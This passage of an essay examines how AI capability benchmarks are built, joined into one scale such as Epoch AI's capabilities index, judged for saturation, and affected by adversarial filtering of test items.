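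The first problem AI solved did come from near the bottom of the scale. It was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian had rated it moderately interesting and had tried several times to solve it. But fame and importance don't reliably predict what AI will solve next. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Many far less famous problems were still open at the time.

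Each problem also stops being a fresh test once someone publishes a solution. Later models may have seen the solution in training, so their success no longer shows that they could have found it themselves. By contrast, old and new models can attempt the same METR tasks, and comparing their results shows how much has changed.

Models can use up open problems quickly. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI released results on 372 of them on one day in October 2026. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Mathematicians can pose more problems, but few suit an automatic benchmark. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says in the podcast that the bottleneck is finding problems that are unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program.

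Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of solved problems often leave out how many others the model tried. For their own test, they fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty, all originally posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős or listed alongside his. Five models each had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

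This design gives a fair comparison of the models available at one time, but here it left nearly all of them with scores near zero. OpenAI's success rate of about 9% came from a different and much larger set of problems, so we can't use the gap between 3% and 9% to judge which model is better at mathematics.

### Which convenience to give up

In the essay on classic reasoning benchmarks, Burnham lists four conveniences they shared: they used only text, each task took an expert a few hours at most, the answers were easy to grade, and expert humans did better than AI. Burnham argues that this combination is now obsolete and that a new reasoning benchmark has to give up at least one of the four.

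Tasks can still be made harder cheaply by not limiting them to text. Burnham's team laid out and numbered the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked AI models at which step of the printed instructions each part first appears. The top models scored around 40%, while people could probably do the task in well under half an hour. MirrorCode uses longer tasks, which make each attempt expensive. AlgoTune and FrontierMath: Open Problems drop the requirement that people can outperform AI on the tasks, but keep automatic grading.

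Using tasks that are hard to grade means paying experts to grade them. First Proof (2026) brought 30 reviewers together for two days in October to grade five AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics. The best system answered nine correctly. Burnham suggests using the judging that people already do for one another. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as students' work. An AI system could also try to win a short-story contest or publish an article in a law review.

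Only the longest tasks and those beyond human ability extend an existing scale. The other two changes mostly add new kinds of task, which may saturate just as quickly.

### Does a longer scale measure anything else?

A critic could object that making one kind of task ever harder shows little about other kinds of work. MirrorCode tests whether a model can build exactly what it is told to. In most software jobs, part of the difficulty is working out what the customer wants, and making the target program longer doesn't test that.

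Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that AI models struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, judged by maintainers' standards. The reference solutions change far fewer lines than a whole MirrorCode program has, so the remaining difficulty must come largely from something other than length.

First Proof found a similar split in mathematics, between solving problems and writing up the solutions well. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, but the reviewers judged that only four of its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately. The system that solved nine received negative average marks for a third of its answers, mainly because of weak exposition. A benchmark that checks only whether proofs are correct would have missed these weaknesses, however hard its problems were.

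Long scales can still be useful despite this objection. Adamczewski wants MirrorCode to answer the limited question of whether AI can do anything in software engineering if told precisely what to do. A series of programs from tens of lines to millions could answer that far better than a mixed collection of tasks. Success also carries over to some extent, since Burnham is confident that models which did well on GPQA can also answer similar science questions. Only tests of less similar work can establish how far success carries over to it.

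## Can many benchmarks be joined into one long scale?

Researchers can also build a longer scale by joining existing benchmarks. Many models that struggle on a new benchmark have done well on an older one, and comparing their scores on the two shows how much harder the new one is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI uses that method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

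The method applies the logistic formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. If model $m$ has ability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, the expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m-D_b)}}$$

As with a single item, a model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark whose items are similar in difficulty tends to have a high slope. Ho and colleagues would have preferred results for individual items, but for many benchmarks only total scores are available.

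### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Here are the scores of three imaginary models on three imaginary benchmarks, each with a slope of 1.

| Model | Old benchmark | Middle benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | not tested |
| B | 88% | 27% | not tested |
| C | not tested | 73% | 50% |

Models A and C have no benchmark in common, but each shares one with Model B, so all three can be placed on one scale. If we set the old benchmark's difficulty at 0, A's score of 50% on it puts A at 0 too. B's 88% on the same benchmark puts B at 2. B's 27% on the middle benchmark puts B 1 unit below it, so the middle benchmark is at 3. C is 1 unit above the middle benchmark, at 4, and its 50% on the new benchmark puts that benchmark at 4 as well. C is therefore 4 units more able than A. The formula also predicts unmeasured results, such as 98% for C on the old benchmark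 and 2% for A on the new one.

The distances depend on the slopes. If the middle benchmark had a slope of 0.5, the same scores would put B 2 units below it and C 2 units above it, moving C from 4 to 6. A fourth model could help us choose between these slopes. If it scored 73% on the old benchmark, we would expect it to score 12% on the middle one if the slope is 1, and 18% if the slope is 0.5. A difference of six percentage points in one result could increase the estimated distance between A and C by half.

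In practice, software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so each link depends on many results. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to them.

Some of the real links are weak. In data that Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the index, only five models had scores on both GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for the AIME contest). All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. The direct link between the two benchmarks therefore comes from scores near the ceiling of one and the floor of the other. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty strengthen the connection.

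### The trend on the joined scale

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Their method estimates ability without using release dates, so it doesn't assume that models improve in a straight line over time. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 points on Epoch AI's index. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

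In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index. Epoch AI had fitted a trend to the leading reasoning models released up to June. Extended to mid-November, that trend gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The record is at the top of that interval, so this single result is only weak evidence that progress has sped up.

### Where is each benchmark informative?

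A benchmark works well only within a certain range of model ability, and some ranges are wider than others. Epoch AI's documentation compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while ARC-AGI, the original version of the puzzle benchmark, has a slope of 0.21. As a result, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best models would take two and a half years to cover that range on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

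We can also calculate how precisely one score measures a model's ability. Epoch AI assumes that scores vary most around the middle of a benchmark's range and less near 0% and 100%. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation at a score of 50%, the standard deviation elsewhere is $2\sigma\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. Dividing this by the steepness of the curve, $\alpha\mu(1-\mu)$, gives the approximate error in ability:

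$$\text{error in ability} \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\alpha\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

The table applies this to both benchmarks, assuming that $\sigma$ is 5 percentage points for each.

| Model's ability | Error from a WeirdML score | Error from an ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 3.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 145 | 2.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 160 | 2.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 175 | 4.5 points | 10.7 points |

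ARC-AGI gives the more precise estimate for models within about 18 points of its difficulty, and WeirdML is more precise outside that range. We would learn very little about a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.2 from its ARC-AGI score. A long scale therefore needs informative benchmarks at every level, and adding ten more at a level that already has plenty would hardly improve the estimates elsewhere.

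The joined scale still has a floor and a ceiling, set by its easiest and hardest benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after adjusting for guessing and similar effects. A model that scored above 90% on almost every benchmark would get no value on the scale until harder benchmarks were added.

Very hard benchmarks are also difficult to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because most models scored so low on them. The difficulty of such a benchmark will become clear only when more models score near the middle of its range.

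### Does the choice of benchmarks affect the result?

*The Benchmark Lottery*, a 2021 paper, ranked the same models on different subsets of tasks from established collections, such as the language benchmark SuperGLUE. The order could change substantially with the choice of tasks.

Combining dozens of benchmarks reduces the effect of any single one on the ranking, but the mix of subjects still matters. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by only 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed on software benchmarks, so adding more of those could have reversed the order.

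Ho and colleagues found similar differences when they compared each model's actual scores with those the formula predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of working out locations from images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The formula can't capture such specialisation because it gives each model a single ability score.

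The collection is also uneven. Ho and colleagues say it probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a version for that field. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

If AI companies train hardest in the fields that benchmarks cover, the index will rise faster than models' ability at other work. The single-field versions of the index don't reveal whether this is happening, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics, but not that models have improved faster at mathematics than in other fields.

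Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Choosing unsaturated benchmarks keeps the index informative about current models. It also means that the selection depends on what current models can do, because benchmarks tend to appear and attract attention when models are beginning to make progress on them.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the trend depended on a few benchmarks by leaving out random groups. In 100 repetitions, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't come from a handful of unusual benchmarks. But removing benchmarks at random leaves the mix of subjects roughly unchanged, and this test can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

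The paper also looked for signs that companies optimise for the benchmarks they report. It compared model abilities estimated from benchmarks on which a major developer had published a score with those estimated from the rest. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the published group, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference that large about a fifth of the time, so it could easily be chance.

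This result is some evidence against heavy tuning for individual benchmarks. It is weaker evidence against training for a whole field, because a model trained on huge numbers of mathematics problems would probably do better on both published and unpublished mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that optimisation can lead it to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weights models optimise more aggressively. If they do, the index understates the lead of closed models.

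Selective reporting is easier to counter. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, and both sources include a model's scores whether they are good or bad. A company therefore can't raise its model's value just by leaving out poor results on those tests.

### What does agreement between benchmarks prove?

The best argument for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how a group of benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A general ability that helps with many kinds of task would produce this pattern.

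Two other causes could contribute to the agreement between benchmarks. A benchmark whose results span many years will agree with almost any other, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at nearly everything. Companies may also train models for both mathematics and coding, so that both improve together while neglected areas improve less. Two benchmarks that rise together for this reason are not independent evidence of general progress.

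METR's time horizons provide a check from outside the collection. Abilities estimated from the joined benchmarks explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The joined scale therefore contains information that individual benchmarks lack, at least about software tasks. However, some agreement was to be expected, because both measures rise over time and include a lot of programming.

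### Are the distances on the scale real?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, which means that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on the logistic formula, which assumes, for example, that going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in ability as going from 73% to 88%, whatever the benchmark's items are.

Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which scores rise in a straight line between 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about as well, explaining 87% of the variation in scores compared with 86% for the logistic curve. But the two formulas imply different distances between models. In the example with three models, the steps from A to B and from B to C are equal under the logistic formula, while under the straight-line formula the step from B to C is about a fifth larger. Both formulas put the models in the same order,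 and the fit gives little reason to prefer one set of distances to the other.

New results can also change the distances between models. The earlier version of the index put OpenAI's o3 at 144 and GPT-5 at 150. In data from September 2026, o3 was at 147, while GPT-5 was still at 150 because Epoch AI fixes its value. The measured improvement from o3 to GPT-5 had halved, although neither model had changed. Epoch AI warns that values may shift slightly when it adds models and results. A three-point shift is small compared with the whole scale, but large compared with the gap between two models like these.

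This uncertainty affects a prominent estimate by Ho and colleagues that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

The benchmarks changed at nearly the same time. Of those Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out in April 2024 or later, and only one, GPQA, in the 17 months before. Many of the newer ones test coding, mathematics or long tasks, where reasoning models are especially strong. Errors in the slopes could also create a false acceleration. If the fit gave the newer benchmarks slopes that were too low, it would exaggerate the distances between recent models, as the lower slope did for Model C.

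METR's time horizons also accelerated in 2024, which supports Epoch AI's conclusion. But METR's scale also joins separately built sets of short and long tasks, so it could suffer from a similar problem. The acceleration may well be real, since reasoning models brought large gains on many tests, but its size is much less certain than the models' release dates or scores.

Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting acceleration on simulated data. With moderate noise, it could detect a doubling in speed within two to three months. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further.

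### How reliable are the rankings?

Spacing the scores differently would not change the models' order, so even if we distrust the index's units, we can use it to say that one model is generally better than another on these benchmarks. This is fairly safe when the models' scores are far apart. For example, GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, well below GPT-5's score of 150.

The order of models with similar values is much less certain. Grok 4 led o3 by 146 to 144 in the earlier version of the index. In the September 2026 data, both were at about 147, with o3 very slightly ahead. Their 90% intervals were almost identical, from about 145 to 148.5, so we can't tell from the index which model is better.

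## Why do benchmarks tend to appear when a capability is already in view?

Most well-known benchmarks came out when the best model could already solve some of their items, and many were nearly saturated two or three years later. The table lists ten benchmarks, including two proposed long before AI could do the tasks.

| Benchmark | Released | Best score at or soon after release | Human score | When the best models neared the top |
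|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (ambiguous pronouns) | 2011 | 58%, in a 2016 contest | over 90% | 2019 |
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 2019 | 20%, in a 2020 contest | about 64% | December 2024 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | September 2020 | 44% | about 90%, estimated for experts | 2024 |
| SWE-bench (software bugs) | October 2023 | 2% | no figure | 2026 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | late 2023 | 39% | 65%, experts | late 2025 |
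| OSWorld (operating a computer) | April 2024 | 12% | 72% | 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | January 2025 | 8% | no figure | not yet |
| OSWorld 2.0 (longer computer tasks) | June 2026 | 21% | no figure | not yet |
| MirrorCode (rebuilding programs) | summer 2026 | 56% | no figure | not yet |
| FrontierMath Erdős (open problems) | 2026 | 3% | unsolved by people | not yet |

Guessing scores 25% on MMLU and GPQA. GPT-3 started a quarter of the way from that score to a perfect one on MMLU, and GPT-4 started about a fifth of the way on GPQA. With this adjustment, seven of the eight tests other than the two oldest started between 2% and 25% of the way to a perfect score. The exception is MirrorCode, where more than half of the tasks were solved at release.

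Some of the later scores come from changed versions of the tests. R&D World (2026) lists a June 2026 score of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, but this was on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the original bugs, so we can't compare it directly with the first 2%. Phan and colleagues reported the 8% on Humanity's Last Exam when they introduced the test in 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but that model could use tools.

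The table can't show how rare early benchmarks are, because a test on which models made no progress for ten years would probably not be famous enough to be included.

### GPQA

Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote GPQA's 448 questions, which are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending more than half an hour per question with full access to the web. Experts in a question's own field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions they later called flawed.

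Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Because of this selection, the experts' 65% on the full question set isn't a fair comparison for a Diamond score.

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. On the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard run by Vals AI, a firm that tests AI models, GPT-4o scores 50%, the early reasoning model o1 73%, and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, 92%. Burnham dates the saturation to that winter, about two years after the benchmark's release. He considers this a long time, since some supposedly hard mathematics tests were saturated as soon as o1 appeared. He attributes the difference to GPQA Diamond's expensive checking, in which experts tried to answer one another's questions.

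By September 2026, the top ten models on Vals AI's GPQA Diamond leaderboard all scored between 93% and 95.5%, a difference of about five questions. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. The highest score since then is 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra, on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page.

### OSWorld

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an AI agent a virtual computer and an everyday job, such as duplicating two slides in a presentation. When it was introduced, people completed 72.36% of the 369 tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. Most tasks were short. A review by Epoch AI cites a median of six actions per task, and people typically needed two minutes.

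According to Aigazine, an agent combining GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 72.6% in December 2025, just above the human score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* shows Claude Fable 5 at 86% in August 2026 and the best specialised agent at 90.2%.

The OSWorld team also revised most of the task instructions and marking scripts in July 2025, and later changed another 10% of the instructions. The human score comes from the original tasks, so we can't say exactly when AI overtook people. Epoch AI found that agents could do 15% of the tasks just by typing commands, and could replace much of the clicking with short programs in another 30%. Some of the improvement may therefore be in programming rather than in using a screen and mouse. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, so a score of 90% could be close to the practical ceiling.

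OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, when the best models were scoring about 85% on the old version. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours each. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at launch, fully completing 20.6% of the tasks.

Whether this counts as a low starting score depends on the grading. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, according to Epoch AI, and full completion means passing all of them. With credit for each checkpoint, the same model scored 54.8%, so on partial scores alone OSWorld 2.0 would seem to have been about half solved at release. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 41.7% for full completion and 77.9% with partial credit, but Steel.dev, which collects agent results, notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading for this run. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, also with partial credit.

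### Tests that came early

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test built on sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The solver has to say what "it" refers to. People find this easy, but the best program in a 2016 contest got only 58% right, when guessing would get about half. Language models passed 90% in 2019.

François Chollet published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The program that won the first contest solved 20% of the puzzles, mostly by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later the best score was still about a third. OpenAI's o3 reached 88% in December 2024, using a very large amount of computation.

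So people can write a test many years before AI can pass it. Both tests were easy to write and mark, and their inventors wanted to expose an ability that machines lacked rather than rank the systems of the day. People could do the tasks easily, which made AI's low scores interesting. The years of slow progress on ARC-AGI were also informative, because language models improved greatly at other things during that time.

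Some recent benchmarks include both easier items and items that are out of reach. Machine Heart's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier* reports that the model failed every task in the top tier of ALE, a test for agents that operate computers. The easier tiers can still distinguish between models. Very hard items can also come from open mathematics problems, such as those in FrontierMath Erdős.

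### Why most tests come late

A benchmark on which every model scores zero can't show which model is better, whether a new training method helped, or how fast models are improving. Most people use benchmarks for these purposes, so they have little use for one that is far too hard. Its makers also can't easily check that the items are in a sensible order of difficulty, because models' answers don't rank items that no model solves.

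Researchers also need something to report. Xie and colleagues could describe a 60-point gap between people and AI and analyse why agents failed. The agents mainly had trouble finding the right place on the screen and didn't know how the software works. Such an analysis is harder to write when agents never get started. This probably discourages researchers from building some very hard tests, but we can't measure how many, because abandoned benchmarks don't get published.

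Researchers do publish benchmarks on which models score close to zero, so the need for results can't fully explain the timing. Scores on SWE-bench started at 2%, and it became one of the most popular coding benchmarks. In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham recalls that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero". He says it is now hard to find tasks that models can't already do.

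Automatic marking restricts the choice of tasks more directly. OSWorld needed a starting state for every task and a script to check the result, and the scripts use 134 different checking functions. Some of the scripts were wrong, even though the tasks are short. One task asks for a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but its script also requires a pick-up time of noon, which is not in the instructions. A reliable script would be far harder to write for a task that takes several weeks and has many acceptable results. Benchmark makers who want automatic marking therefore tend to choose short tasks with a precise goal, and models often learn to do these first.

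Many benchmark makers also expected slower progress. Epoch AI's essay *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* (2025) suggests that researchers who worked on language models in 2016 rarely thought the models could do economically useful work. They may therefore have deliberately chosen cheap, simple stand-ins for real tasks because they saw no reason to build realistic tests.

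Benchmark makers who expect slow progress also release an easier test than they planned. Suppose they pick tasks on which the best model scores 5%, and the benchmark has the slope Epoch AI estimated for ARC-AGI, 0.21 per point on its capabilities index. At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, the best score will be about 19% after six months of work and 50% after a year. Something like this happened with MirrorCode, which Adamczewski had planned as a very hard test. Makers can therefore seem to have waited for a capability when they actually started work well before it appeared.

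Many new benchmarks also exist to replace old ones. Dan Hendrycks released MMLU in 2020 as a harder alternative to the language tests of the time, and later helped create Humanity's Last Exam when people considered MMLU too easy. People who build a replacement look for tasks that the best current models mostly fail, and sometimes test every candidate question on those models first.

Of these explanations, the use of benchmarks to compare models probably matters most. It would give benchmark designers a reason to choose tasks within reach even if marking were easy and everyone's forecasts were accurate.

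### What a late start does to the chart

Steady progress can look like a sudden leap if a chart begins just before the steep part of the curve. Suppose again that a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, and that the best models gain 14 index points every year. The best score, measured once a year, would be 0.01%, 0.3%, 5%, 50% and 95%. If the benchmark comes out in the third year, its chart starts at 5% and climbs to 95% in two years. The chart leaves out the first two years, when scores were below 1% but models were improving just as fast.

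Scores take longer to rise on a benchmark with a lower slope, such as WeirdML, but the chart would also start shortly before the visible gains and end when they stopped.

Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. This is how long models take to master tasks on which they have already begun to succeed. It is little evidence about tasks that nobody has put in a benchmark because AI can't yet attempt them, so charts of these benchmarks are not a good reason to expect AI to master any new task within a few years of the first test.

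Benchmark makers can fill in scores from before a benchmark existed by running older models on it, as long as those models are still available. This doesn't help with tasks that models can't do yet. If models score zero on a task for years, developers have little reason to report the result, and researchers who collect published scores may never come across the task.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

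Akhtar and colleagues took some of their 60 benchmarks from 61 reports by large AI developers. Each of these had to appear in at least five of the reports, which favours tests on which companies have results they want to report. They also required up-to-date leaderboards listing several models.

To measure saturation, they compare the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$. For a benchmark with $n$ items, they calculate

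$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}},\qquad S=e^{-R^2}$$

$R$ is the gap between the two models' scores relative to the uncertainty in those scores. The index $S$ is close to 1 when $R$ is small and close to 0 when $R$ is large. The study calls $S$ high if it is at least 0.7 and very high if it is at least 0.9. It counts the 29 benchmarks that reached 0.7 as saturated, and 14 of them reached 0.9.

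On the Vals AI leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, the best score is 95.45% and the fifth is 93.94%. With 198 questions, SE is 8.4 percentage points, so $R$ is 0.18 and $S$ is 0.97, which means the benchmark is very highly saturated.

The usual formula for a standard error divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. With the usual formula, GPQA Diamond's index would be 0.64, which they would call moderate. When they applied the usual formula to all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The finding that nearly half are saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula.

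The index also doesn't distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which the best models are stuck, because it treats the highest observed score as the ceiling, however low that score is. Suppose the five best models score between 46% and 54% on a 400-item test. The index is 0.77, so the test counts as highly saturated, although the models still fail about half the items. If all five models scored zero, the index would be 1, its maximum.

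Many benchmarks stop separating the leading models within two years. Among those released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference wasn't statistically significant, although age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers analysed all the properties together. The study may understate the effect of age because it required a current leaderboard, and people often stop updating the leaderboards of old, easy tests.

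Size was the other consistent predictor, and larger benchmarks were less saturated. More questions do measure small differences better, but part of this result follows from the formula for the saturation index. If GPQA Diamond had 100 times as many questions and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.97 to 0.73.

Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example, but it is probably saturated now. On Epoch AI's fitted curve, a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.2 should score above 99% on ARC-AGI.

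Several other precautions made no clear difference to saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice or other fixed answers. Multilingual benchmarks appeared less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private showed no clear benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to rule out a benefit.

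### Is a benchmark that saturates early a failure?

In the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham argues that a benchmark is useful even if a model scores 100% on the day the benchmark is released, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. Adamczewski adds that people who complain about flawed benchmarks should consider how much worse off they would be without any.

Their argument works well for questions about what AI can do now. An accountant would learn something important from a perfect score on a new bookkeeping test. But the score wouldn't show how quickly models had acquired the skill, or which of the best models was better at it.

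Burnham suggests publishing a small trial version first, with tasks from the harder end of the planned range, to avoid spending months on a test that models will have mastered by the time it is finished. If models solve the trial tasks, the makers can move on to another project. Adamczewski thinks academic habits have slowed benchmark development, because researchers often work for months on a polished paper before they share anything. He would prefer gradual releases, as in open-source software. He also guesses that AI tools already double his speed at building benchmarks.

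A small trial is better at exposing a test that is too easy than at showing how much room models have left to improve on it. If a model fails all ten trial tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At the current pace of progress, a test on which models start at 26% will become too easy much sooner than one on which they start at 1%.

Burnham's rule for finding new benchmarks is to take a task that someone wants done today and spend half a day trying to get an AI system to do it. If the system still fails, the task is suitable. This rule should keep producing useful tests, but it favours tasks that people already think of giving to AI. To record progress on abilities still years away, benchmark makers would also have to include tasks they expect every model to fail for a long time.

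## What happens when items are chosen because current models fail them?

To find hard items, many benchmark makers collect more items than they need, run one or more AI models on them, and keep only those the models get wrong. This is called adversarial filtering, and the models used are called filter models. Filtering reliably produces a test with low scores, but those scores reflect luck and mistakes in the answer key as well as ability.

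### How filtering works

SWAG, a 2018 multiple-choice test of common sense, was an early example. Language models generated its wrong answers, and items that were easy for a filter model were then removed. HellaSwag repeated the process in 2019 with stronger models.

People wrote new items for ANLI (2020) to make a particular model fail. Each item has two short texts, and the solver has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The writers saw immediately whether the model had answered correctly and had an incentive to cause errors. The model was BERT-Large in the first of three rounds and RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Before each later round, the researchers trained that round's model on the items from earlier rounds.

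AFLite, another method from 2020, filters an existing dataset. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) adapted it to filter test items in four steps.

1. They trained the filter model on a small part of the training data and used it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on random portions of the training items, using only those numbers, and had each classifier predict the answers to the test items.
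3. They removed every test item that a large enough share of the classifiers got right.
4. They removed easy training items in the same way and repeated the process until few were left to remove.

### Is a filtered test fair to every model?

Phang and colleagues used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter model on four datasets, then tested all 18 models on every filtered dataset. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, have the same format as ANLI, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions about common sense.

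Filtering with a stronger model generally made the test harder for all models, not just the one used as the filter. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. On the items left after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

However, the ranking of models changed with which model was used to filter the items. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters left the scores within a range of about ten points, so a few items could change a model's place. Nearly every model fell several places when tested on items it had filtered, and none rose. The same seems to have happened with ANLI. In the last two rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, but RoBERTa-Large, the filter model, scored markedly worse.

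These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each one for a specific task. The effect may be larger or smaller for current models, but some of the unfairness comes from simple arithmetic, which applies to any model.

Suppose a benchmark maker has 1,000 candidate items. A model never solves 500 of them and solves each of the others half the time. The maker runs the model once on each item and keeps the failures, which are the 500 it never solves and about 250 of the others. If the maker runs the same model again on these 750 items, it solves about 125 of them, so its score rises from 0% to about 17% although the model hasn't changed.

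This happens because some of the failures were bad luck. If $p$ is the model's chance of solving an item, the item stays in the test with probability $1-p$. The model's expected score on a second attempt is therefore

$$\frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{\text{average of } (1-p)}$$

where both averages cover all the candidates. If the maker keeps only items that the model fails twice, the score on the next attempt falls to 10%, and with three failures it falls to about 6%. Extra attempts reduce the effect of luck, but they cost more.

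Now suppose a second model solves half of the items that the first model never solves and none of the rest. Both models would score 25% on all 1,000 candidates. On the filtered test, the second model solves 250 of the 750 items, or 33%, which is twice the first model's score.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that when a benchmark keeps only the items that one model, the filter model, gets wrong, another model can lead it either by making fewer errors than the filter model or simply by making different ones. The different errors don't count because they fall on items that were removed. Researchers could exploit this, they point out, by avoiding the data used to train the filter model.

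They also object that filtering can remove whole skills from a test. If the filter model is already good at negation, for example, few items that depend on negation will remain. A later model could then be bad at negation without losing many points. The benchmark would mostly cover the filter model's weaknesses, even if it were still presented as a test of language understanding.

### Why filtering collects faulty items

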